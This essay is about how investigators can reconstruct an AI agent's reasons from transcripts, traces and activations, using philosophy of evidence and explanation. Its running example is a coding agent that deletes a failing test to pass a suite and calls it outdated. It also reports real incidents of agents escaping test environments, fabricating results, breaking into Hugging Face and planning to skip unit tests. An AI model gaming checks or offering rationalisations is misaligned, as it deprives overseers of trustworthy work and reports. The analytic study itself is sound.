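# Reconstructing an AI system's reasons from its outputs and internal traces

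## What a run leaves behind, and what a reason is

Reconstructing an AI system's reasons means working out, after the fact, why it gave a particular answer or took a particular action. These systems are language models, which produce text, and agents, which are language models that software connects to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some cases are trivial, as when a programmer wonders why an assistant rewrote a file, but others are serious. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them by escaping test environments or fabricating results. METR wants investigators of the worst such cases to find out what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent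 root-cause investigations*.

Investigators can only work from what the system leaves behind, and that depends on how it produces text in the first place.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each possible next token is, and software draws one. That token joins the end of the sequence, the longer sequence goes back in, and the model computes again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the procedure as

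$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $S_k$ is the sequence after $k$ steps, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model (with the random draw folded in) and $\oplus$ means "append". The loop runs until the answer is complete.

The numbers that $\mathcal{M}$ computes on each pass, for each piece of text, are its activations. They don't accumulate into a private memory from one step to the next. The model would compute the same ones again from the same tokens. Real systems keep a cache to avoid repeating the work, but Levy and colleagues point out that the cache holds nothing beyond what the tokens already determine. Anyone who has the exact tokens and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) can therefore redo the arithmetic months later and recover the activations, apart from small numerical differences.

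Levy and colleagues offer an analogy. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you walked in. In each interval you can read the board and add a single word. You would probably write intermediate results on the board. You might also do several steps in your head before writing one down, and you might use abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

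### Written reasoning, and agents

Most current models write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes Claude restating the question, trying approaches, abandoning those that fail and checking intermediate results. The answer tends to be better because it can draw on all of this.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* counts "reasoning tokens" separately from input and output tokens, but a model generates the words of its reasoning the same way it generates the words of its answer. The difference between reasoning and answer is in how developers train them. They train the answer to suit whoever will read it. Some training methods score only the final answer, and under those, as Levy and colleagues note, the reasoning can take any form as long as the answer is right.

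An agent wraps a second loop around the first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The model may make hundreds of calls before it writes its final message. The main product is often the changed code on the user's machine, and the final message may be a single line.

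A run is one occasion on which a model works on a task, from the first input to the last output. Its transcript is the text record: inputs, written reasoning, actions and their results. Its trace is everything the run leaves besides the output, including the written reasoning, the log of actions and any recorded activations. Usage varies in the literature. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), for example, uses "execution trace" for an agent's recorded behaviour, and describes a method for turning it into a step-by-step report and then a short narrative for end users. Such a narrative can describe every step correctly without explaining why the model took it.

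### Who holds the records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would want after something goes wrong: every input and output of the model and of the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools), the exact versions of everything, the settings that control the random draw, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. Normally, no single party has all of this.

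| Record | User | Developer, or the company that deploys the agent | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, closing message, changed files | Yes | Request and message, while logs last | If someone shares them |
| Log of actions and tool results | Often, if the agent runs on the user's machine | Yes, while logs last | By arrangement |
| Full written reasoning | Only for models the user runs from published weights | The developer, while logs last | By arrangement |
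| Standing instructions and scaffolding code | Sometimes public | Yes | The public part, or by arrangement |
| Activations | Only for models the user runs from published weights | The developer can recompute them | Rarely |
| Training data and training history | No | The developer | Rarely |

The row on written reasoning surprises people because many products display text labelled "thinking". With Claude, that text is a summary written by a different model. Most of the newer Claude models return no thinking text by default, and the customer receives the full reasoning only in encrypted form, as Anthropic explains. In a personal blog post, *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his disk and finding only a 600-character signature where the reasoning should have been. OpenAI's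 servers similarly send Codex a readable summary and an encrypted block. Models with public weights are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* is addressed to people who run the company's open-weight model themselves and do get the raw text.

Records also go missing. In 2025, Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers opt for no retention, and Ezell and colleagues concede that a full investigation may then be impossible. In long runs, when the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and continues from there. An investigator who reads only the original transcript will be wrong about what the model had to go on after that point.

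A missing record can hide the whole reason for an output. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in conversations about other things. According to xAI's account, which Ezell and colleagues cite, someone had changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation) to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A user who could see only the conversation would have had to guess the cause.

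Outsiders depend on the developer's consent for most of this. METR (2026) ranks the information it handles by sensitivity, placing hidden chains of thought one level above transcripts from public models and at the same level as access to non-public models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. According to METR, a thorough inquiry needs more than such a visit: complete transcripts, the ability to run the models involved, interviews with staff and searches through the training data.

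### Four things "why" can ask for

Even with every record in the table, it would be unclear what to look for, because "why did it do that?" can be any of at least four questions. An invented example helps distinguish them.

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to make a test suite pass. A test suite is a set of small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. One test, which checks that an online shop rejects expired vouchers, fails. The agent edits the voucher code twice, but the test still fails after each edit. The agent then deletes the test, and the suite passes. Just before the deletion, the agent writes in its reasoning that the test is outdated, and it repeats this in its closing message. Ezell and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought during an evaluation contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests.

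The programmer most likely wants the agent's reason, meaning the consideration it acted on. The agent may have deleted the test because the test was outdated, or because a deleted test cannot fail. Everything in the action log fits both explanations. Philosophers dispute when, if ever, a cause of a model's output counts as a reason, but these two candidates should at least lead to different behavior. An agent that deletes tests because they are outdated should leave a current one alone.

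A justification is a consideration that supports the act, or that someone claims supports it. "The test was outdated" is one. The programmer can assess it without knowing anything about the agent, by checking whether the shop still issues vouchers that expire. The test might really be outdated, and the agent might still have deleted it only because it was failing. If something else settled the choice and the claim that the test was outdated was brought in to support it, the justification is a rationalization, even though it is true.

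One can also ask for the mechanism, meaning which activations, computed from which parts of the transcript, made the delete command a likely continuation. The answer might trace the command to the two failed edits or to the word "pass" in the instruction, or it might contain nothing a programmer would recognise as a consideration.

Finally, the explanation may lie in the training history, if training rewarded passing suites without checking how they came to pass. That would explain why the agent has the tendency, but it would apply equally to sister runs in which the agent left the test alone. Such histories are hard to establish, even for the developer. An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. In an explanation quoted by Ezell and colleagues, the company guessed that several training changes had combined to cause this, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

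The same deletion can have a true justification, a different reason, a mechanism and a history. People go wrong when they ask for one of these and accept another. Usually they ask for the reason and accept a justification, because the agent supplies a justification unprompted.

Ezell and colleagues instead distinguish system factors, contextual factors and "cognitive errors". The programmer said to make the suite pass but did not say to leave the tests alone. The four questions can miss this omission, but their scheme includes it as a contextual factor. It is also the easiest thing in the story to fix. They use "cognitive error" to mean an observable flaw in what an agent does, without implying a human-like mental state. The same caution applies to the word "reason".

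### Faithful and plausible

Any answer to these questions is an explanation, and explanations can be good in different ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) stresses a distinction from earlier work that other researchers often blur. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers, and faithful if it correctly states what produced the output. It can be either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. They imagine a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the actual basis of the prediction.

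They also argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. For example, "The test was outdated" sounds right as an explanation for the deleted test because programmers know that tests often go out of date, and they can know this without knowing anything about the agent.

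Usefulness is no substitute for an accurate account of what the model did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do, as a quality separate from the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words as "important" whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

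How much must a faithful explanation contain? It can't contain everything, since any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out, and for that reason Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, spell out what to look for in written reasoning:

- The steps are causally relevant. If one can replace a step with its negation and get the same conclusion, the step was idle.
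- The conclusion depends on the stated steps, and not on some ulterior factor.
- The account is complete, in that it discloses every critical cause. It need not list every internal computation.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of its subject.

The fourth condition fits poorly with the other three because a model can reason poorly and still report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this before calling all four jointly necessary. The first three are the relevant ones for the deleted test. If the agent would still have deleted the test had its written reasoning said the test was current, then the remark that the test was outdated did not affect the deletion. If the two failed edits led to the deletion and the reasoning never mentions them, the account is incomplete.

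### The awkward position of the written reasoning

The model generated its statement that the test is outdated token by token, with the same procedure that generated the delete command a moment later. Nothing in that procedure compares the statement with the activations that produced it. The statement looks more like an explanation than anything else in the trace because it is in English, comes just before the command, and has the form of a reason. But written reasoning is not an independent record of the model's computation, so it needs to be explained along with the command.

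Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in counting problems, each from the ones before it. To compute 42, the program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, which it writes down as it goes. Nobody would call that list an explanation of how the program got 42. A variant could write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 instead and subtract ten whenever it read them back. It would work just as well, but the list would mislead anyone who read it. On this view, written reasoning is the state that a process needs in order to continue, and its English meaning may be irrelevant.

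Levy and colleagues say, with support from experiments, that the text is not a faithful explanation. The arithmetic alone shows only that it need not be one. Unlike a list of numbers, "the test is outdated" is a claim about why something happened, and by Barez and colleagues' standard it could be faithful while leaving out most of the computation. Whether that reason affected what the system did in a particular run is a question of fact about the run, which reading the sentence more closely won't answer.

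## Why evidence depends on the question asked

The programmer whose agent deleted the voucher test wants to know why it happened, and has a log of actions and the sentence "the test is outdated". These become evidence only once the programmer decides what to ask, and a small change in the question can make a useless record decisive.

Archaeology helped lead R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943), a British philosopher, to the view that evidence depends on the question asked. From 1912 onwards he spent his summers directing excavations of Roman sites in northern England, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006), and he travelled around the country transcribing Roman inscriptions. An archaeologist who wants to know when and why the builders of a ruined fort put up each wall has to start with those questions and look for things that would answer them.

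### Statements as answers

In *An Autobiography* (1939), Collingwood set out what he called a logic of question and answer. He thought that nobody can tell what a statement means without knowing which question it answers. Logicians usually treat a proposition, roughly the content of a statement, as true or false by itself, but Collingwood thought that a logic which considers answers without their questions is false. The nLab wiki collects the main passages.

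One of his examples is a car that won't start. The driver takes out the first spark plug, tests it and finds that it works. This doesn't explain why the car won't start, but it completely answers the question the driver was asking, which was whether the first plug was to blame.

Mistaking which question a statement answers can also make consistent statements seem contradictory. Suppose the agent's closing message says both "the test was outdated" and "I removed it so that the suite passes". A reader who takes both as answers to "why did you delete it?" will think the agent has changed its story. But the first may answer "was it all right to delete the test?" and the second "what did deleting it achieve?", in which case both can be true. A person usually has a particular question in mind. It is less clear whether a language model does, but the transcript often shows what prompted the text.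 If the standing instructions require the agent to defend every change it makes, then "the test was outdated" answers a request for a justification, and the programmer shouldn't assume that it answers anything else.

Questions also have presuppositions. *An Emendation of R. G. Collingwood's Doctrine of Absolute Presuppositions* (Ketner, 1973) explains Collingwood's account in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) with an archaeologist who asks whether a mark means "man". The question presupposes that the mark means something. That presupposition answers an earlier question, whether the mark is part of a piece of writing, which presupposes that there is writing on the object. Without its presupposition, a question "does not arise", in Collingwood's phrase, although anyone can still say the words.

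The programmer's question, "Which consideration led the agent to delete the test?", rests on a similar chain of assumptions. It assumes that some consideration did, which in turn assumes that the agent deleted the test, and not a clean-up script that ran at the same time. Even the deletion is an assumption until someone checks that the file hasn't moved to another folder.

### Who killed John Doe?

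Collingwood's fullest treatment of evidence is a detective story in *The Idea of History* (Collingwood, revised edition 1993). John Doe, a blackmailer, lies dead across his desk with a dagger in his back. The handle has fresh green paint on it, like the paint on the gate between his garden and the rector's. It's unlikely that anyone saw the murder, but three people come forward. An elderly neighbour confesses. A poacher claims he saw the squire's gamekeeper climbing in at the window. Then the rector's daughter, in great agitation, confesses too.

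The village constable can tell that the daughter's confession is false, because she isn't strong enough and probably doesn't know enough anatomy. A historian who works by copying out the statements they have decided to believe, which Collingwood calls "scissors-and-paste" history, would now discard the confession. The constable instead asks why she is lying. He reasons that she must be shielding someone, most likely her young man, Richard Roe, a medical student who spent the night at the rectory. Her statement is worthless as evidence about who killed John Doe, but the fact that she made it is good evidence about whom she suspects.

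A programmer can treat "the test is outdated" in the same way, by asking what follows from the agent's having written it at that point in that run. But Collingwood goes too far when he claims that a proper historian never asks whether such a statement is true. The constable had to work out that the confession was false before he had reason to wonder why she made it. Collingwood seems to have seen this elsewhere. Fear draws on the full range of his writings to argue that historians of philosophy must ask whether an old theory is true. The programmer likewise needs to find out whether the test was outdated, because the agent's sentence needs a different explanation if the test is plainly current than if it is ten years old.

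The constable then gets so caught up in working out whom the daughter suspects that he forgets to ask who did it. Inspector Jenkins of Scotland Yard does better by asking smaller questions in a sensible order. He first asks whether Richard killed Doe before that night's thunderstorm. Richard's tracks in the mud start a few yards from the rectory's garden door, so he had got only that far when the rain began. The inspector next asks whether Richard killed Doe afterwards. There is no mud on the study floor, and Richard could hardly have stopped to take off his shoes, since the murderer had to strike before Doe woke up or leaned back. Richard is therefore innocent, and the inspector can go on to ask what brought him out into the garden.

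The clean floor matters most here. An officer listing the contents of the study would not have written "no mud", or would have had to add "no snow" and "no feathers" too. The absence of mud became evidence when the inspector asked whether a man in muddy shoes had been in the room. Similarly, the programmer's log doesn't show the agent opening the file's history, which records who changed the test and when, and is an obvious place to check whether the test is out of date. A reader can easily overlook that missing command until they ask whether the agent checked.

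Collingwood concludes that "question and evidence, in history, are correlative." Anything is evidence if it helps answer the question one is asking now, and nobody can list in advance what that will be. He approves of Hercule Poirot's scorn for the detective who crawls about the floor collecting anything that might be a clue. For people who investigate AI systems, this advice is better suited to reading records than to storing them, because companies delete logs on a schedule and someone has to decide what to keep before the questions exist.

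### The parts of a why-question

Having a question is one thing and stating it fully is another. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as a set of three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the proposition that the questioner wants explained. $X$ is the contrast class, a set of alternatives $\{P_1, \dots, P_k, \dots\}$ that includes the topic. $R$ is the relation of relevance, which determines what can count as an answer. Someone who answers "because $A$" claims that the topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, that $A$ is true, and that $A$ is relevant in the way $R$ requires.

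People usually leave the contrast class unspoken. Why did the agent delete the test?

- Rather than edit the voucher code a third time: perhaps because two edits had already failed.
- Rather than stop and report the failure: perhaps because the instruction was to make the suite pass.
- Rather than delete some other test: because this was the one that failed.

All three answers can be true at once, but a programmer who wanted the second will learn little from the third. In van Fraassen's example, Adam ate the apple rather than the pear because Eve offered him an apple, but someone who asks why he didn't refuse it wants to know his motives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* describes explaining, very roughly, as showing what picked out the actual fact from the possibilities.

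The relevance relation is even easier to miss. Why did van Fraassen get up at seven? If the question is about the events that led up to it, he can answer "because the milkman's clatter woke me". If it is about his motive, he would answer that he had no reason, really. The clatter woke him and he got up from force of habit. He mentions the clatter both times, but only the first time does he count it as an answer. Collingwood draws a similar line in a passage that nLab quotes. A scientist who asks why litmus paper turned pink wants to know on what kinds of occasion it does so, while a historian who asks why Brutus stabbed Caesar wants to know what Brutus thought that made him decide to. (Collingwood believed that the historian finds out by thinking Brutus's thought again, which he called re-enactment.)

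The agent's reason for deleting the test, the mechanism inside the model and the training history correspond to three choices of $R$. The two failed edits are certainly among the events that led up to the deletion, but that doesn't establish whether the agent also treated them as a reason to delete the test.

Van Fraassen assesses an answer by how likely it is to be true, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other available answers. To judge how far an answer favours the topic, we have to set aside the knowledge that the topic is true. The programmer already knows that the agent deleted the test, so if we include that knowledge, the deletion has probability 1 under every explanation.

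An answer can favour a topic while making it less probable, because favouring is comparative. In one of van Fraassen's examples, ten outcomes each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the topic to 0.090 but lowers the nine rivals to about 0.00001, so the topic is now far more probable than anything else in its contrast class.

An explanation that looks good can also become irrelevant once another is known. Suppose a company's newer agent deletes tests more often than its older one, but the company gave the newer agent most of the jobs with the instruction "make the suite pass". On each kind of job, with or without that instruction, the two agents delete tests equally often. Once we know the instruction, knowing the agent's version doesn't help explain the deletions. Philosophers say that the instruction "screens off" the version. Van Fraassen's example is a university where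 women had a lower admission rate than men only because they tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people.

None of this establishes which explanation is true. A deletion was fairly likely whether the agent thought the test was outdated or just needed the suite to pass, so both explanations are candidates. To choose between them, the programmer has to work backwards from the rest of the trace.

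### The likelihood test

Collingwood demanded certainty from historians but let detectives settle for probability, because a court has to decide promptly. Someone investigating an AI agent is usually in the detective's position, since a programmer may have to decide the same day whether to keep using the agent.

Suppose $E$ is a piece of evidence and $A$ and $B$ are two rival answers. $P(E \mid A)$ means the probability of finding $E$ if $A$ is true. The test is that $E$ favours $A$ over $B$ when

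$$P(E \mid A) > P(E \mid B)$$

Under the law of likelihood, evidence $E$ favours hypothesis $A$ over hypothesis $B$ if $E$ is more probable given $A$ than given $B$. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (Vieland, 2016) credits the law to Ian Hacking's work of 1965. On many accounts, the ratio of the two probabilities also measures how strongly $E$ favours $A$. Evidence that fits $A$ therefore doesn't favour it over $B$ if it fits $B$ equally well.

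Let $A$ be "it thought the test outdated" and $B$ be "the suite had to pass". The probabilities below are invented.

| Evidence | If $A$ | If $B$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote that the test was outdated | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| It never opened the file's history | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

An agent that deleted the test because it thought the test was outdated ($A$) would very probably say so. But an agent that deleted it to make the suite pass ($B$) would often write the same thing, since agents tend to justify a deletion and this is the obvious justification. So the sentence favours $A$ only slightly. Skipping the history is expected under $B$ and a little odd under $A$.

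If the programmer begins by thinking $A$ and $B$ equally likely, the odds are 1 to 1, and each piece of evidence multiplies them by its ratio:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(B \mid E_1, E_2)} = 1 \times 1.2 \times 0.25 = 0.3$$

If $A$ and $B$ are the only candidates, odds of 0.3 to 1 give $A$ a probability of $0.3/1.3$, or about 23%. The sentence hardly changed the odds, even though it is in plain English and directly about the test, whereas the fact that the agent never ran the command cut them to a quarter.

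The result also depends on the starting odds. In a codebase full of abandoned tests, the programmer might start at 4 to 1 in favour of $A$. The same evidence would then give $A$ a probability of about 55%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. If $A$ is true, learning that the agent wrote the sentence must not change how likely it is to have skipped the history, and the same goes for $B$. People are most likely to get this wrong when a claim is repeated. The agent wrote "outdated" in its reasoning and again in its closing message, but it wrote the closing message with the reasoning already in front of it. The repetition was therefore close to certain under either hypothesis and adds almost no evidence. If the agent had made the claim ten times and the programmer counted each one at 1.2, the claims would multiply the odds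 by about 6.2 and put $A$ at 61% instead of 23%.

How strongly the sentence supports $A$ also depends on the rival hypothesis. A third hypothesis is that the agent mistook the test for a duplicate of another one. It would then probably have written "duplicate", and the chance of its writing "outdated" might be 0.1. Against that rival, the same sentence favours $A$ by 9 to 1. So it makes little sense to ask whether the written reasoning is strong evidence without specifying the rival hypothesis.

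If the programmer instead asks what justification the agent offered, the sentence can be all the evidence required. The agent said the test was outdated. The probability of finding those words is close to 1 if that was the justification and close to 0 if the agent offered none. A manager who needs to know what the agent told its user can stop there. The problem arises when somebody copies the answer into a report under the heading "reason for deletion", which presents the justification the agent offered as its actual reason.

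### Is evidence then subjective?

Investigators choose their questions, and the question determines which evidence is relevant, but this doesn't let them make the evidence mean whatever they like. Mud on a study floor is irrelevant to whom the daughter suspects and decisive for whether Richard went in, whoever is asking. Once the programmer has fixed the topic, the contrast and the kind of answer wanted, they can't choose which answer is true.

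Collingwood made this harder to defend by claiming that statements are also true only as answers to questions. A related view of explanation, which *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises, holds that the truth of "this happened because of that" depends on the relevance relation and contrast selected by the context. An investigator doesn't need to accept either view. If investigators include the contrast and the kind of answer they want in the written question, little is left for the context to determine.

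Van Fraassen is also very permissive about relevance. If the question is about the events that led up to a conductor warping, he would count spells cast by witches as relevant and rule them out only in the later assessment. This works only if somebody carries out that assessment.

Assigning the likelihoods is a more serious worry. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a critique of the law as an account of evidence, points out that its defenders tend to restrict it to simple statistical hypotheses, each of which assigns a definite probability to the data. "It thought the test outdated" assigns no such probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* notes that scientists in many fields generally agree on the likelihoods. Where they disagree, the degree of support reflects the judgment of whoever assigned the values, which in the deleted-test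 case is the programmer.

This is a limitation, but the calculation does show what the disagreement is about. Suppose a colleague thinks that an agent bent on passing the suite would write "outdated" only half the time. That raises $A$ to about 31%, which still leaves $B$ well ahead. The figure would have to be as low as 22.5% to bring $A$ level with $B$. The result is far more sensitive to the other row of the table. Perhaps agents often judge a test outdated from its code alone, without checking the history. If an agent that sincerely thought the test outdated would skip the history 70% of the time, rather than 20%, $A$ rises to 51%, about level with $B$. The two of them now know which figure to measure, and they can start by looking at how agents behave in other runs.

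They shouldn't read too much into the size of a ratio, though. Vieland reports that Hacking himself saw by 1972 that a given ratio doesn't represent the same strength of evidence from one application to the next. Vieland thinks proper calibration can fix this. Until someone calibrates the ratios for explanations of what agents do, a rule such as "accept any reason favoured by 10 to 1" would suggest more precision than anyone has.

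### Reasons that never existed

A question can presuppose something false. Collingwood's example is "Have you left off beating your wife?", which a man who never beat her can't correctly answer with yes or no. Another example, from *An Essay on Metaphysics* as summarized by EBSCO, is that calling a length of cord a clothes-line presupposes that somebody put it there on purpose. "What was the agent's reason?" may also presuppose something false. Perhaps the agent acted on neither candidate reason, and a delete command was simply a likely continuation after two failed edits.

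An inquiry can proceed even if it rests on a false presupposition. As Ketner explains, Collingwood held that a presupposition gives rise to a question by being supposed, whether or not it is true. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question presupposes that at least one relevant answer is true, but it can also properly arise for people who don't know whether one is, as long as nothing they accept rules it out. The programmer can therefore ask for the agent's reason, but must be prepared to learn that there wasn't one. Van Fraassen calls a reply that denies a presupposition a corrective answer.

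In practice the hypotheses also need to include $N$, that the agent acted on no consideration. Suppose that under $N$, as under $B$, the agent would have written "outdated" with probability 0.75 and skipped the history with probability 0.8. If the programmer starts by giving $A$, $B$ and $N$ a third each, they end at roughly 13%, 43% and 43%. The evidence counts against $A$ as much as it did before, but it can't separate $B$ from $N$. $B$ had 77% in the two-way comparison partly because $N$ was left out. The programmer can still say that the agent probably didn't act on its stated reason, but has no grounds yet for saying what it did act on, if anything.

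### Questions framed after reading the record

Investigators often read the transcript first and decide what to ask afterwards. Collingwood saw the danger of this in theorists who arrange all of history into a single scheme. He thought such schemes had no value for discovering historical truths, and remarked that many patterns can be found in any large collection of facts, which would include a transcript with several hundred tool calls.

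Likelihoods are easy to abuse in this way. Suppose that the programmer, after reading everything, rewrites $B$ as "the suite had to pass, and the agent was going to call the test outdated and not look at its history". Call this $B'$. The evidence has probability 1 under $B'$, compared with $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ under $B$ and $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ under $A$. The rewrite raises the likelihood ratio in favour of the "suite had to pass" explanation from 3.3 to 5.6, even though the programmer has learned nothing new.

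The error is in the starting odds. $B'$ is a much more specific claim than $B$, so its starting probability should be lower, at $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, against 0.5 for $A$. The final odds of $B'$ to $A$ are then $0.3 \times 1$ to $0.5 \times 0.18$, which is 3.3 to 1 again. An investigator who makes this correction therefore gains nothing by tailoring the hypothesis. But few people make it in their heads, and a story that explains every detail is very persuasive.

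Inspector Jenkins has a simpler safeguard, which is to check his story against evidence he hasn't looked at yet. By the time he suspects the rector, his story covers the paint, the mud and Richard's silence. If the rector did it, he probably burned his gloves, so there should be ashes and perhaps metal buttons in the rectory dustbin. The rector would also have had to get rid of a wet jacket, which might have paint on it. When the inspector looks, he finds the buttons, and he finds paint on the jacket's right cuff.

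The programmer can do the same. If the agent deleted the test because it was outdated, we would expect it to show some interest in other outdated tests, including ones that were passing. Nobody has checked yet whether the suite contains any or whether the agent mentioned them, so the programmer can't have built the hypothesis around the answer. If the agent read three obviously obsolete tests that passed and left them alone without comment, that counts against $A$. It also helps to settle the questions before opening the files, and METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack worked from seven questions fixed in advance.

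### Writing the question down

A page of notes is enough, provided that the investigator writes it before reading further.

| What to write down | For the deleted test |
|---|---|
| What happened, in terms that the log supports | The agent ran a command that deleted the expired-voucher test |
| Rather than what | Rather than leave the test in place and report that it still failed |
| What kind of answer would count | A consideration the agent acted on; a defence of the deletion won't do |
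| What the question takes for granted, and how to check it | The agent deleted the file, and no script did; the file hasn't moved; the agent acted on some consideration |
| The rival answers, with "none of these" among them | It thought the test outdated; the suite had to pass; it took the test for a duplicate; it acted on no consideration |
| How likely each piece of evidence is under each rival, and where the figure comes from | "Outdated" in the reasoning: 0.9 and 0.75 for the first two, both guesses |
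| Which pieces of evidence depend on one another | The closing message repeats the reasoning, so count them once |
| What the investigator had already read when writing this | The reasoning, the closing message and the action log |
| What nobody has looked at yet, and what each rival predicts there | Other outdated tests that were passing: some sign of interest if it thought the test outdated, probably none if the suite had to pass |
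| What decision depends on the answer, and by when | Whether to let the agent edit tests without approval; today |

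## When a cause of the output counts as the system's reason

An investigation of the deleted test could find several causes, such as the two failed edits, the word "pass" in the instruction and perhaps something the model computed about the age of the test. The programmer still has to decide which of these, if any, was the agent's reason.

### Davidson's "because"

Most later work on this question starts from the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson treats a reason as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as wanting to clear out tests that no longer match the shop's rules, paired with a belief that this particular action is of that kind.

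A reason explains an act only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are all descriptions of one act. Wanting light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, because he had no reason to do that. Similarly, when the agent deleted the voucher test, it may have removed the shop's only check on expired vouchers. If a manager asks why the agent removed that check, the right answer may be that it had no reason to, even if it had a reason to delete the test.

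Davidson argued, against William Dray and many other philosophers at the time, that giving someone's reason for an action means giving a cause. His opponents held that a reason makes the action intelligible by fitting it into a pattern, and that this is enough to explain it. Davidson replied that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that being why they did it. For example, a man might want to lose weight and think exercise would help, but exercise only because his doctor bullied him into it. He exercised and had that reason, but he didn't exercise *because* he had it. Davidson thought the difference had to be causal, since nobody had offered another account of that "because". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, he thought only a causal account could pick out the reason we acted on from the many reasons we have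 for what we did.

The agent, likewise, may have had the test's being outdated as a reason and not have acted on it.

Davidson's account also allows that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In his example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive made them do it. So even a sincere report from the agent wouldn't establish which motive caused the act.

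An investigator can also make a causal claim without knowing a law that supports it. Davidson is certain that a rock broke a window he was watching, although he can't predict which blows break which windows. Some law presumably covers the case, but it needn't mention rocks or windows. An investigator can therefore hold that a belief caused the deletion while expecting any exact laws to be about activations.

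### Causes that take a wrong turn

Being a cause isn't enough to count as a reason, however. Davidson discusses an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, but he doesn't seem to have killed the victim intentionally.

The trouble can also arise inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would have justified, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. A reason has to cause the act in the right way, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

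Suppose a language model represents a test as outdated, and this leads it to write the word "outdated" in its reasoning. In its training text, that word often comes shortly before a deletion, so the word alone makes a delete command more likely, and the model deletes the test. Writing "This test is by no means outdated" would have had the same effect. The representation caused the deletion, but its meaning played no part in how it did so, which seems a good ground for denying that it was the model's reason. Some people suspect that everything a language model does is like this.

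### A state inside the model

On the representational view, the agent acted on a reason only if something inside it represented that consideration and caused the act. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that an investigator would have to identify both the proposition represented and the model's attitude towards it. Finding the active concepts wouldn't be enough, since a model in which both "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters because the model may believe a proposition, aim to make it true, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. The agent's judgment that the test was outdated could support deleting it, but merely supposing so to work out what would follow could not.

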